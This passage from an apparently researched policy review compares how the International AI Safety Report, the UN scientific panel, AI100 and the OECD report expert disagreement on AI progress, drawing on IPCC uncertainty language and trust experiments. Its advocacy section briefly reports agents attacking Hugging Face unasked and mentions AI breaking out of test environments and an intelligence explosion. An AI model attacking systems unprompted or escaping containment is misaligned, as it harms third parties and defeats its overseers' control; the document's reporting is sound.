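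These scenarios avoid one fault of the three scenarios that LEAP gave its panel, because they include an option for experts who expect no further progress. Each also comes with an explanation of what would lead to it. For example, progress might stall if larger training runs brought diminishing returns and investors withdrew.

The OECD gives no probabilities for its scenarios, so readers cannot tell whether nearly all experts expect one of the middle two or are split between the extremes. Those situations call for different preparations. The Forecasting Research Institute had already collected such probabilities for its scenarios, and the OECD could just as easily have asked a panel about its own.

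The scenarios also describe only AI's future capabilities, so an official who knew that the "progress continues" scenario was correct would still not know what to expect for employment.

### Findings, disputes and gaps in one section

The same part of the edition, on capabilities by 2030, separates what researchers know from what they dispute. The findings are mostly measurements. Developers have increased the computing power used to train the largest models about fivefold a year, and the training data two and a half times a year. The edition cites one study for the growth in task length. That study found that AI could do programming tasks that take people 30 minutes, at an 80% success rate, and that this length had doubled every seven months.

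Bengio and colleagues mark disputes with phrases such as "experts disagree", and their most useful passage concerns adoption. Software developers took up AI coding assistants within one to four years, while medical AI that performs well in research often needs another three to five years before hospitals use it widely. Some experts expect adoption in other sectors to speed up once companies see real gains from AI. Others think organisations and regulators need years to adapt, however good the technology is. Governments that expect rapid adoption may write rules too early, while those that expect slow adoption may write rules that are too weak. Officials can learn from the passage what is in dispute, the reasoning on each side and the practical consequence, but not how many experts hold each view.

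Scientific assessments of AI can report disagreement in numbers. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. The superforecasters' median rose to 18% when they assumed that AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects.

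The writers do not make clear who gave that last figure, so it cannot show whether the two groups disagree about capability. If the superforecasters gave it, then assuming more capable AI brought their answer close to the experts' original one. A reader would still need the experts' answer under the same assumption to know whether this removed the disagreement, and the passage does not include it.

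The writers then list three gaps in the evidence: researchers cannot reliably predict when AI will gain a given ability, know little about limits such as the supply of data after 2030, and have hardly any data on how much AI speeds up its own development. The writers suggest watching tests on real work, how fast training methods improve, and whether new kinds of ability appear. These indicators are sensible, but without thresholds they give little help in choosing between scenarios. An official would need to know, for example, what result on real work in 2028 should make her drop the slow scenario.

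Some of the figures are inconsistent, and a reader could mistake the inconsistencies for expert disagreement. The section's opening summary says training compute could grow 125-fold by 2030, while the main text puts the growth at about 3,000-fold if the trend continues. Both figures match fivefold annual growth, the first over three years and the second over five. According to the section, training methods also become an estimated two to six times as efficient each year, and at the upper end of this range developers could match a given capability with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. But sixfold annual gains over four years would cut the compute needed by a factor of about 1,300.

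### The UN panel's preliminary report

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven subjects the report covers, from AI science and the economy to human rights and child safety. The panel's next annual report will inform the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page.

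The panel estimates that the complexity of the tasks AI can do doubles every four to seven months, which may let AI take on work that takes people days or weeks. It also warns that shortages of energy and good data could hold back progress. According to Infostart's summary of these findings, *Egyre több a megtévesztő magatartású AI, miközben küszöbön a nagy ugrás* (2026), the panel considers it unclear whether productivity gains from AI will raise economic growth and how AI will affect employment.

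The range "four to seven months" covers most of the disagreement about AI's future, even though it sounds precise. Two members of the panel could both accept it and still expect very different futures. If AI could do half-hour tasks at the end of 2025, as in the Safety Report, and the length of those tasks doubles every seven months, AI will be able to do tasks of about 190 hours, or nearly five working weeks, by the end of 2030. If the length doubles every four months, the figure is about 16,000 hours, or eight working years.

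Tucker and colleagues, of the AI Policy Lab at Umeå University, criticised the report a week after it came out. They pointed out that the panel's mandate is to document both scientific consensus and disagreement. But they found that the report presented a "smoothed broad consensus" and addressed disagreement only by remarking that no member endorses every point.

This criticism is fair, because the remark would be true whether each of the 40 members objected to a different minor point of wording or 19 of them rejected the main warning. The panel does report uncertainty, for example about growth and employment, but "unclear" can mean either that every member is unsure or that confident members contradict each other. According to Xinhua, the panel told governments that they face conflicting evidence, so an account of the conflicts would have been useful to them. This report was preliminary,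 though, and the one due in 2027 could still provide such an account.

The other main objection concerns the panel's independence. Tucker and colleagues note that the panel names its donors but gives no amounts or conditions, and publishes no declarations of its members' interests. Its secretariat sits in a UN office that has its own policy aims. They also find it unclear whether governments can alter the panel's text, as governments can when they approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change line by line. They stress that none of this is evidence that anyone has influenced the findings. One of the critics, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so they are unlikely to oppose the idea of having one.

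One proposal for reporting disagreement better is for the panel to state what counts as consensus and how it treats minority views, set out competing positions and the basis for each, and use calibrated language, with a fixed term for each level of confidence. An anonymous poll would be easy to add. If the panel had polled its 40 members on the doubling time and published the spread of their estimates, readers would know whether members shared the range of four to seven months or whether it was a compromise between two camps.

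### Whether AI100 contradicts the UN panel

Four months after the UN panel described AI's rapid progress, the AI100 report seemed to describe the opposite. Scaling, or building AI with ever more computing power and data, drove the main advances of the past five years. The first of the report's 12 takeaways is that scaling is now running into limits on both. According to Constantin's summary, developers are short of new high-quality data, and computing power for the most advanced models costs too much. The AI100 panel expects the next advances to come from better algorithms, smaller models and giving models more time to reason.

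The UN panel's doubling time measures what AI can do, while AI100's remark concerns one way of improving it, so capabilities could keep growing quickly after that method slows. This may already have happened once. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI probably used less computing power to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 did better on a range of tests. The UN panel also mentions limits on data and energy, but neither panel predicts that progress will stop. In its last takeaway, AI100 calls the recent pace unprecedented and suggests that the next five years will be just as surprising if that pace continues.

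AI100 is much harder to reconcile with the Safety Report, in which Bengio and colleagues conclude that developers could keep increasing computing power at the current rate until about 2030 without running out of chips or electricity. They expect the largest training runs of 2030 to need between 4 and 16 gigawatts, and think US power supplies can probably support runs of about 10 gigawatts. They say developers have nearly used up the good text on the public internet, but that video could supply at least a hundred times as much data if researchers learn to use it well.

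This difference arises partly because what is physically possible may not be worth paying for. The Safety Report also says that returns may diminish, since the largest training runs already cost about $500 million in computing alone and the next generation may cost $1–10 billion. Experts still disagree about whether investors will keep paying, and whether video and AI-generated data can replace human writing as training data. Evidence on the first question will arrive soon. If the computing power used in the largest training runs is still growing fivefold a year in 2028, AI100 will have announced the limit too early.

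AI100 also covers AI's economic effects. Its panel found no sign of AI in national economic statistics or company returns and concluded that "AI is not yet paying its way". This finding and the UN panel's doubling time can both be true if adoption is slow, or if test results overstate what AI can do at work. Neither panel's headline findings help a reader choose between these explanations, and an official who read the two findings together might think that the experts disagree about how good AI is.

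### Comparing the three

The Safety Report describes disagreement in the most detail. It usually makes clear whether a dispute is about the pace of progress, AI research, adoption or jobs, and it often gives each side's reasons. It is much less clear about who disagrees and how strongly, because it usually calls the parties just "some" and "others". Readers can identify them by following the references, but this takes effort and few officials will do it.

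Acemoglu and Narayanan were senior advisers to the 2026 edition, and Narayanan's co-author Kapoor belonged to the writing group. Korinek and Lifland, who expect far greater change than those three, reviewed drafts. Bengio and colleagues could have asked each of the five for a forecast, the assumption it depends on most, and the evidence that would change it. The answers would fit on two pages, and officials would learn whether the five disagree about AI or about the economy.

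AI100's 12 takeaways contain no disputes. They read as the joint view of 12 people, and the fear of a financial bubble appears with no indication of who shares it. A short list of conclusions is easier to remember than a description of who disagrees about what, and AI100 has no mandate to document disagreement, as the UN panel does. But a reader who knows only the takeaways would not learn that other experts think scaling can continue until 2030.

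### Shared people and shared evidence

Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it looks. For example, both describe how proof of harm may arrive too late for governments to act on it. An official who reads both might count this as two independent findings.

More than 30 people write the Safety Report with Bengio, and the UN panel has another co-chair and 38 other members, so his role in both doesn't mean he determines their content. He does have strong public views, and said at the UN launch that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Tucker and colleagues complain that the panel gives catastrophic risk more space than the everyday harms of existing systems, which they say matches the research interests of some prominent members, whom they do not name. They want the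 panel to explain how it chose its priorities. AI100 is a better independent check, because neither its chair nor the other members Constantin names (Peter Norvig, Toby Walsh and Sara Hooker) helped write the 2026 Safety Report or served as senior advisers to it.

All the assessments also depend on AI companies for evidence. Tucker and colleagues accuse the UN panel of inconsistency because it warns that developers test their own systems for safety, but relies on evidence from developers and groups close to them for its claims about capability. Their example, the doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete, is weaker than their general point. The best-known estimates of that kind come from METR, which is not a developer, although it needs companies' cooperation to test their newest models.

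The panel has few alternatives to company data. The Indian Express' *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act* quotes the panel describing the institutions needed for independent assessment as "embryonic". Without company data, the panel would know much less about the most capable systems, which companies often use internally before anyone else can test them.

A better response is to label evidence from AI companies, as the Safety Report does. The interim report, which Bengio chaired, put an asterisk beside every reference published by an AI company and every preprint with at least half of its authors working for one. The 2026 edition also uses asterisks. Its section on 2030, for example, cites three sources for the claim that most evidence on reasoning techniques comes from mathematics and programming, and all three have asterisks. Readers can therefore see at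 a glance that independent researchers have yet to confirm much of this work. The labels do not show whether or how the writers adjusted their conclusions.

### How quickly the assessments go out of date

The report by Bengio and colleagues appeared in February 2026 but used only evidence published before December 2025, so it did not include METR's January estimate that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 89 days. The report's own estimate was seven months. Both could be correct, because the report's figure covers six years and METR's covers only the period since 2024, but they imply very different forecasts. Bengio and colleagues used the slower trend to project that AI would complete tasks of several hours at an 80% success rate by 2027. Naam reads METR's data as showing that Claude Mythos Preview had reached about four hours by spring 2026.

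Their forecast for mathematics, which gave AI a 50% chance of solving 75% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath by 2030, became outdated just as quickly. According to Phillips, the UN panel reported in July that the best FrontierMath score had risen from 19% to 88% within a year. The two figures may cover different sets of problems, but the difference is too large for that to make the forecast accurate. By METR's measure, AI has also passed the OECD's "progress stalls" scenario, in which systems in 2030 do tasks that take people hours. That scenario still looks realistic on reliability, since OpenAI's agents fail at most research tasks of that length.

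At the UN panel's rates, the tasks that AI can do become three to eight times as long in the year between two annual reports. Over the five years between AI100 reports, they would become at least 380 times as long. The AI100 panel acknowledges that its report "will be out of date by the time you read it". A five-year cycle suits questions whose answers change slowly, such as what the public wants from AI or how states govern it, but it is too slow for estimates of what AI can do.

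Descriptions of disagreement have stayed relevant much longer than measurements of AI capabilities. The interim report of May 2024 raised the question of whether scaling would be enough or whether AI needed new breakthroughs. Every capability figure in that report is now obsolete, but Sarma and colleagues still listed the question among their three cruxes in 2026. Researchers polled that October were divided over it, and AI100 took a position on it in November. An annual assessment could therefore keep a list of such questions, with the number of experts on each side and the result that would change their minds, and use its short updates to report which answers had changed.

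## Lessons from climate assessments and communication experiments

Governments have used scientific assessments of climate change for much longer than assessments of AI. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations bodies set up to review climate research, has published major assessments since 1990. It gives its authors a fixed term for each level of uncertainty, and psychologists have tested how well readers understand these terms. Their experiments suggest that readers understand numbers better than words and trust them more. Researchers know much less about how readers react when experts disagree.

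### The IPCC's calibrated language

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gives authors two scales, including a likelihood scale that expresses probabilities in words.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
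| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". When authors know enough to give a narrower range, such as 90–95%, the guidance recommends using the numbers instead of the word.

Authors describe how far they trust a finding on a five-level confidence scale, from very low to very high. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high. The evidence rating depends on type, amount, quality and consistency. Confidence rises with both ratings. If both are weak, authors report the two ratings without a confidence level. Confidence differs from probability, since someone can have very high confidence that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads.

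Authors should also rate causes and effects separately when one finding depends on another. This would help with AI, because most forecasts of its impact have several steps. Suppose it is likely that AI will be able to do a paralegal's work by 2030, and likely that law firms will then employ fewer paralegals. The chance of both could be as low as 0.66 × 0.66, or 44%. A summary that called the job losses "likely" without stating the condition would mislead its readers.

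*Confident, likely, or both?* (Janzwood 2020) notes that the IPCC had not updated its rules for expressing uncertainty since 2010, although critics had found that authors applied them inconsistently. *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (Dethier 2023) points out that the IPCC calculates likelihoods with two kinds of statistics that define probability differently. The only meaning common to all uses of "likely" is therefore how well the evidence fits a claim according to some method. Most AI forecasts are expert judgements, so they would largely avoid this problem, but the choice of experts would matter more.

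### An AI forecast in the IPCC's form

AI has probably already reached the level that the International AI Safety Report projected for 2027, so an updated forecast needs a harder target. In the IPCC's form, it might read:

> It is likely (66–100%) that by the end of 2027 an AI system will complete programming tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours, with an 80% success rate on tests like METR's.

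The IPCC asks for a "traceable account" of the reasoning behind each finding. For this forecast, the account could start from the rough estimate that the best system managed ten hours in November 2026. Reaching 40 hours takes two more doublings, or eight months at one doubling every four months. The forecast would fail only if the doubling time lengthened to nearly seven months. A panel might rate the evidence as medium, since the starting figure is an extrapolation, and the agreement as high if most members accepted the trend. The IPCC expects authors who state a likelihood to have high confidence in it, so a panel with lower confidence would have to say so.

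This works because the forecast concerns a defined test and extends a measurable trend. The form works less well for a claim such as "by the end of 2030, AI will run software projects at ordinary companies as reliably as people do". *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* describe different processes by which AI might learn to do this. Suppose half of a panel accepts the first account and gives the claim a 90% chance, while the other half accepts the second and gives it 10%. The average is 50%, or "about as likely as not" on the scale, although nobody on the panel believes that.

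Mastrandrea and colleagues anticipate part of this problem and tell authors not to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. If scientists poorly understand the process that determines an outcome, authors should give no confidence level, rate evidence and agreement separately, and explain what the outcome depends on. The panel would then report "medium evidence, low agreement". Reporting this is more honest than reporting 50%, but a panel whose ten estimates were spread evenly from 10% to 90% could report the same rating.

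A clearer report would give a separate forecast for each model of how AI learns. It would state that success by 2030 is very likely if AI can learn what it needs inside an AI company, but very unlikely if it has to learn from years of use by customers, and that the panel is split five to five over which is true. The guidance allows this because it tells authors to decide early where to describe a range of views and where to give a collective one. It also suggests that each author write down an estimate before the group discusses it, since groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. Both models could still be wrong, and Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that experts tend to underestimate uncertainty that comes from an incomplete understanding of how a system works.

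### The ice sheets missing from the 2007 projection

The IPCC's 2007 sea level projection shows how this kind of uncertainty can disappear from a summary. Its Fourth Assessment Report projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 cm by 2100. The models behind this range included the expansion of warming water, the melting of glaciers outside the polar regions and the gradual response of the ice sheets. They left out rapid changes in the flow of ice from Greenland and West Antarctica into the sea (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, *The Limits of Consensus*, 2007).

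Scientists had already seen such changes on the Antarctic Peninsula, where a large section of the Larsen B ice shelf broke up within about five weeks in early 2002 and the glaciers behind it then flowed faster into the ocean. The models did not reproduce the collapse or the faster flow. West Antarctica holds enough ice to raise sea level by about 5 m, so losing a tenth of it would add about 50 cm and nearly double the top of the projected range.

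The 2007 summary for policymakers mentioned that ice sheets might contribute more to sea level rise. But its range was narrower than the one in the 2001 assessment, with a lower maximum, so a reader who looked only at the numbers would have thought that scientists had become more certain. The 2001 summary had also given a figure for West Antarctica's possible contribution after 2100, but the 2007 summary did not mention West Antarctica, presumably because its authors no longer trusted the models enough to agree on a number. *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (Curry, 2012) quotes researchers who similarly describe a consensus about West Antarctica that broke down between the two assessments.

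Oppenheimer and colleagues argue that the search for consensus draws attention to the expected outcome, and that policymakers then anchor on the published numbers. The IPCC's long chapters explained what the models left out, but the summaries often made these warnings cryptic or omitted them. The IPCC could have asked experts for their own estimates of the ice sheets' contribution, or extrapolated from observations. Oppenheimer and colleagues compare the case to assessments of ozone loss. Most models omitted certain chemical reactions that researchers had dismissed, and the assessments played down the gap until scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985.

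In a related argument, the climate scientist Hansen (2007) said that scientists' caution about sea level could help to lock in future disasters. *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), a letter replying to Oppenheimer and colleagues, disputed the cause, calling it misleading to suggest that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk. But the omission of the ice sheets is not in dispute, and it would have misled readers whether the IPCC's authors wanted to reach agreement or had no number they could defend.

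Forecasts of AI's economic effects have a gap similar to the one in the IPCC's 2007 sea-level range, which left out future acceleration in ice flow. Aghion and Bunel's task-based range for extra growth, for example, leaves out the faster research that they expect from AI. An assessment that printed only this range would repeat the IPCC's mistake. The evidence for the missing effect is weaker for AI, however, because satellites and field researchers had recorded faster ice loss for years, whereas nobody has yet seen AI-driven research raise a country's growth.

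### The case for consensus, and for government approval

Reporting a consensus can also be useful. Oppenheimer and colleagues themselves credit the IPCC's first assessment with helping to start negotiations on the UN climate convention, and the second with contributing to the Kyoto Protocol. When opponents of a policy claim that scientists know nothing, a joint statement gives officials something firm to rely on. It also protects readers from false balance, in which journalists give a lone dissenter as much space as the large majority. Oppenheimer and colleagues argue that consensus had become less important by 2007 because it had already served these purposes.

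AI experts could make an informative joint statement on some questions but not on others. They could agree, for example, that AI's scores on many tests have risen quickly. But Amodei and McCrory would both sign a statement about unemployment in 2035 only if it were so vague that an official would learn almost nothing from it.

Governments take part in the IPCC's consensus. Contributing scientists supply text and data, and lead authors combine these into chapters and respond to expert reviewers (Herrando-Pérez et al., 2019). Government representatives then go through the Summary for Policymakers line by line, according to *Even the IPCC undersells the climate emergency* (2019). This gives the summary unusual authority, because a government that has accepted a sentence will find it hard to dispute that sentence in later negotiations.

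Approval also lets governments press for softer wording, and readers cannot tell whether a cautious phrase came from the evidence or from a negotiator. IEEE Spectrum reported in its introduction to an interview with Oppenheimer that the IPCC sometimes omits hotly debated points to get its main message across. An AI panel that did not need government approval might therefore still leave out its own members' disagreements.

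### What readers think "very likely" means

Readers often misunderstand the IPCC's probability words. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) showed 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences adapted from the 2007 assessment. The volunteers estimated the probability that the IPCC authors had in mind. One group saw only the sentences, and another could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. Two other groups saw a numerical range beside each probability word. One of these groups saw the IPCC's range, and the other saw a narrower one.

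The next table compares the median estimates of the two groups that read sentences without numbers and the two groups that read sentences with numbers.

| Term | IPCC's meaning | Words only | Words and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Readers interpreted the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and a quarter of them thought that "very likely" meant less than 70%. Adding the numerical ranges to the sentences cut the share of estimates outside the IPCC's range from 53% to 41%, a modest improvement given that the correct range was on the screen. Some of the remaining errors may come from the wording of the sentences, because half of those with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" contained a double negative, such as a statement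 that heatwaves are very unlikely *not* to become more frequent.

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) found the same pattern in a much larger study, with almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. Readers in every sample understood the statements as less extreme than the authors intended. Putting numbers beside the words brought readers closer to the intended meaning and made the words more similar in meaning across languages, which would be useful to a UN panel.

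Budescu also recommends changing the definitions to fit ordinary usage. He and his co-authors derived new ranges from how Americans use the words and tested them on British and Australian answers. About 40% of the answers matched the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, found a similar advantage over the definitions that American and British intelligence agencies use. Changing definitions would make it harder for the IPCC to compare new reports with old ones, but an AI panel that has not yet chosen its terms could adopt the better ranges.

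Readers also need to know what event a probability refers to. Budescu and colleagues give the example of a "large abrupt transition" in ocean currents. Two people may disagree about its probability because they have different ideas of what counts as large. "AGI" and "rapid progress" are ambiguous in the same way, and printing a number beside "likely" doesn't clarify what they mean.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

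Officials and scientists sometimes worry that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments that tested this with 4,249 people. In the first, 1,122 people read about UK unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group read only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. A second group also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000). In place of the range, a third group read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

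People who saw the number with no uncertainty stated rated their trust in it at 4.52 on a scale from 1 to 7. The rating was 4.31 among those who saw the range, a drop that could be due to chance, and 3.51 among those who saw the vague sentence. Across all four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and the vague sentence by 0.55. Trust in the people who produced the number hardly changed with the range (−0.03) and fell slightly with the vague sentence (−0.21).

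The experiments also covered immigration, a divisive subject in Britain. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less, but stating the uncertainty affected them no differently from anyone else. In a field test with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website, adding the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate of 3.9% made the figure seem less certain without measurably reducing trust.

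Disclosing uncertainty did not increase trust in any of the experiments. Readers also had trouble judging the size of a range. In the second experiment, halving or doubling the range made no significant difference to how uncertain they thought the number was. This is worrying for AI forecasts, where the ranges can be enormous. Readers who see the median economist's range of 1% to 7% for annual growth under rapid AI progress may not realise how wide it is unless the text adds that the economy would double in about 70 years at 1% and in about 10 years at 7%.

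All of this evidence concerns present facts, but Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, also tested forecasts. They first showed 10,519 people in 12 countries a figure for how many older COVID-19 patients needed hospital care, and found that giving a range slightly lowered trust in the number but not in its source. They then gave 2,309 people in the UK either current or projected figures for COVID-19 deaths. Giving a range made little difference to trust in either case, while saying only that the figures were uncertain could reduce trust in both the figures and their source.

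The evidence on forecasts is mixed, though. Kerr and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people trusted scientists less after seeing a range for future COVID-19 deaths instead of a single number. Even so, writing "the effect on employment is unclear" in an assessment may be the worst option both for keeping readers' trust and for informing them.

### When experts contradict each other

Nearly all of these experiments concern direct uncertainty, which is uncertainty about a number itself. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes this from indirect uncertainty, which is doubt about the quality of the evidence behind the number. A dispute about which model to believe is closer to indirect uncertainty, and a range cannot express it.

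In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025), people read 16 short news articles in which one scientist made a claim and another called it debatable. The researchers varied whether the critic was an expert in the relevant field and had an interest in the outcome, for example by working for a company that sells weight-loss pills. The participants were 105 students, 110 people from various countries and 105 Australians.

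In all three samples, people trusted the first scientist 0.5 to 0.7 points less on a scale from 0 to 10 when the critic was a relevant expert. They also believed the claim slightly less. The critic's interest in the outcome mattered much less. It affected belief in the claim among the students but had no significant overall effect in the other samples. The Australians trusted a critic with such an interest about one point less than a disinterested one, but this did not restore their belief in the disputed claim.

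This is a reason to be careful with labels such as the asterisks that the Safety Report puts beside company research. Readers may notice that a source has an interest, trust it less, and still let its argument influence them. The experiment is only indirect evidence, because the critic was the one with an interest and the claims were about neutral subjects such as the flight of birds. Every article also contained a disagreement, so the experiment could not measure how much disagreement itself reduces trust.

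Van Antwerpen and colleagues cite surveys in which people with less education more often blamed disagreement between scientists on incompetence, while those with more education tended to blame the complexity of the subject, chance or bias. An assessment that explains why its experts disagree might therefore keep more trust than one that only reports the disagreement, although these surveys did not test this.

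None of these experiments compares a group of uncertain experts with a group of confident experts who contradict each other. There also seem to be few if any experiments published in 2025 or 2026 in which researchers tell people what experts agree or disagree about on AI and measure what they learn. Researchers could easily run one by describing the earlier panel of ten unsure economists to some readers and the panel with two confident camps to others. They could then ask readers how many of the economists expect growth above 5%, how much they trust the economists, and what they think the government should do.

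### How far this applies to AI

The advice to put numbers beside probability words probably applies to AI with little change, because readers misunderstood the words in every language and sample that Budescu and his co-authors tested. Most participants were members of the public, though, and officials who read forecasts every week may understand the words better. The findings on trust are a weaker guide because they concern unemployment statistics and pandemic projections, which come from public bodies and usually had much narrower ranges than forecasts of AI's effects.

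AI changes much faster than the climate, so a likelihood rating can become outdated while it is still under review. Each rating would need to include its date and the result that would change it. Oppenheimer and colleagues suggested that the IPCC publish more short reports on single risks, written by small groups or even competing teams, and hold full assessments no more than once a decade. This approach suits AI better than climate science. Competing teams could also show policymakers what two different models imply without first agreeing on one. Line-by-line government approval would be hard to fit into such a schedule.

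The IPCC's confidence scale cannot by itself account for where AI experts work. If eight of ten experts on a panel worked for AI companies, or relied on those companies' unpublished results, their agreement would be weaker evidence than the same agreement among scientists who had made their own measurements. The IPCC's guidance already describes evidence as strongest when it comes from several independent lines. An AI panel could apply that rule strictly by rating a capability claim as "limited evidence" until someone outside the company had reproduced it. Otherwise, readers would have to allow for the experts' company ties themselves, and van Antwerpen and colleagues' results suggest that many would not.

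## Assessments, advocacy and policy decisions

People who want a particular decision compete with scientific assessments for officials' attention. In 2026 they included more than a thousand employees of AI companies, the chief executive of one of those companies, and academics and company scientists who co-wrote a paper.

### What advocates told governments

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including chief executives and chief scientists, published the letter "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down, as Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

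Fortune called the letter's wording careful and slightly vague, which probably helped it attract so many signatures. Someone who sees a 5% chance of runaway progress and someone who sees an 80% chance can both want a way to slow it down. But an official who reads the letter can't tell how likely the signatories think such progress is, or how much they disagree.

In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) called for regulators to test the most capable models as they test aircraft, and to block any that fail. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued for slower progress because AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly by helping to build its successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with the same access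 as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments seek agreements with authoritarian states.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that develops better AI. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, the limit might mean waiting 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop more advanced ones. Amodei still rejects a complete pause, partly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

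The joint paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), was published in September. An intelligence explosion would compress years of AI progress into months or less. More than 20 people wrote the paper, including Bengio, Korinek, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They want companies to report how much of their research AI does, and someone to monitor high-stakes experiments and be able to stop them, according to the Greek news site InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

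Donors can also influence policy without publishing a forecast that others can check. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, spent almost $500 million supporting Republicans in the 2026 midterm elections, according to the L.A. Times column *Elon abandons Trump, but AI marches on* (2026). He has many interests besides AI, so this figure does not measure lobbying about AI. Amodei wrote in June that Anthropic would back its proposals on model testing and job losses with substantial funding.

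Critics of Amodei's plan do not necessarily expect less capable AI than he does. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself while Anthropic is winning the race. Congressman Greg Casar wants to ban superintelligent AI permanently. They disagree with Amodei largely about who should decide and how much risk is acceptable.

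### What advocacy adds and what it leaves out

Advocates can respond much faster than assessment panels. Amodei's September essay, for example, discussed that summer's events. People inside AI companies also see new systems before anyone else. And advocates say what they want done, whereas the Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues makes no specific policy recommendations.

Advocates say less about how likely their forecasts are and who rejects them. Amodei worries that within 6–12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but he gives no probability. He also believes that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts without argument that careful companies can make the risks very small.

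The joint paper is more balanced. It acknowledges that limited hardware, tasks that are hard to automate and diminishing returns to research could prevent an intelligence explosion. But GovAI's summary emphasises preliminary evidence that the feedback loop could overcome such obstacles, and an official is more likely to read the summary than the paper. Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that AI can advance far ahead of its use in the world, did not co-write the paper.

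It is hard to tell from advocates' financial interests which way they are biased. By one estimate, Anthropic's stock market debut in November gave nearly 600 employees more than $100 million each. A slowdown could make their shares less valuable, so employees who signed the letter may have argued against their own interests. But a slowdown that applied to every company could also protect the leader from its rivals.

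Officials increasingly seek advice from AI evaluators, who audit systems on behalf of the companies that make them, according to CalMatters' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Evaluators know the systems well, but a METR employee told a California Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, as CalMatters reports in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. They are also experts mainly in what AI can do. An evaluator can tell a legislator whether an AI agent can break out of a test environment, but is no better than an economist at predicting the agent's effect on employment.

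### Citation and influence

In California, an expert report helped shape a law on AI safety. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety testing of large AI models. He then set up an expert group co-led by Fei-Fei Li, a prominent opponent of the bill. The group sought comments from more than 60 experts, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of 'Irreversible Harms'*, and published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Three months later, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires developers of large models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents.

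In *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses* (EIN Presswire), Newsom's office says the report's recommendations "helped lead to" the law. This is weak evidence of the report's influence, because politicians like to credit experts for decisions they might have made anyway. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, provides better evidence by tracing the law's basic design to the 2025 report. Under that design, companies choose and disclose their safety practices, and the state checks their claims.

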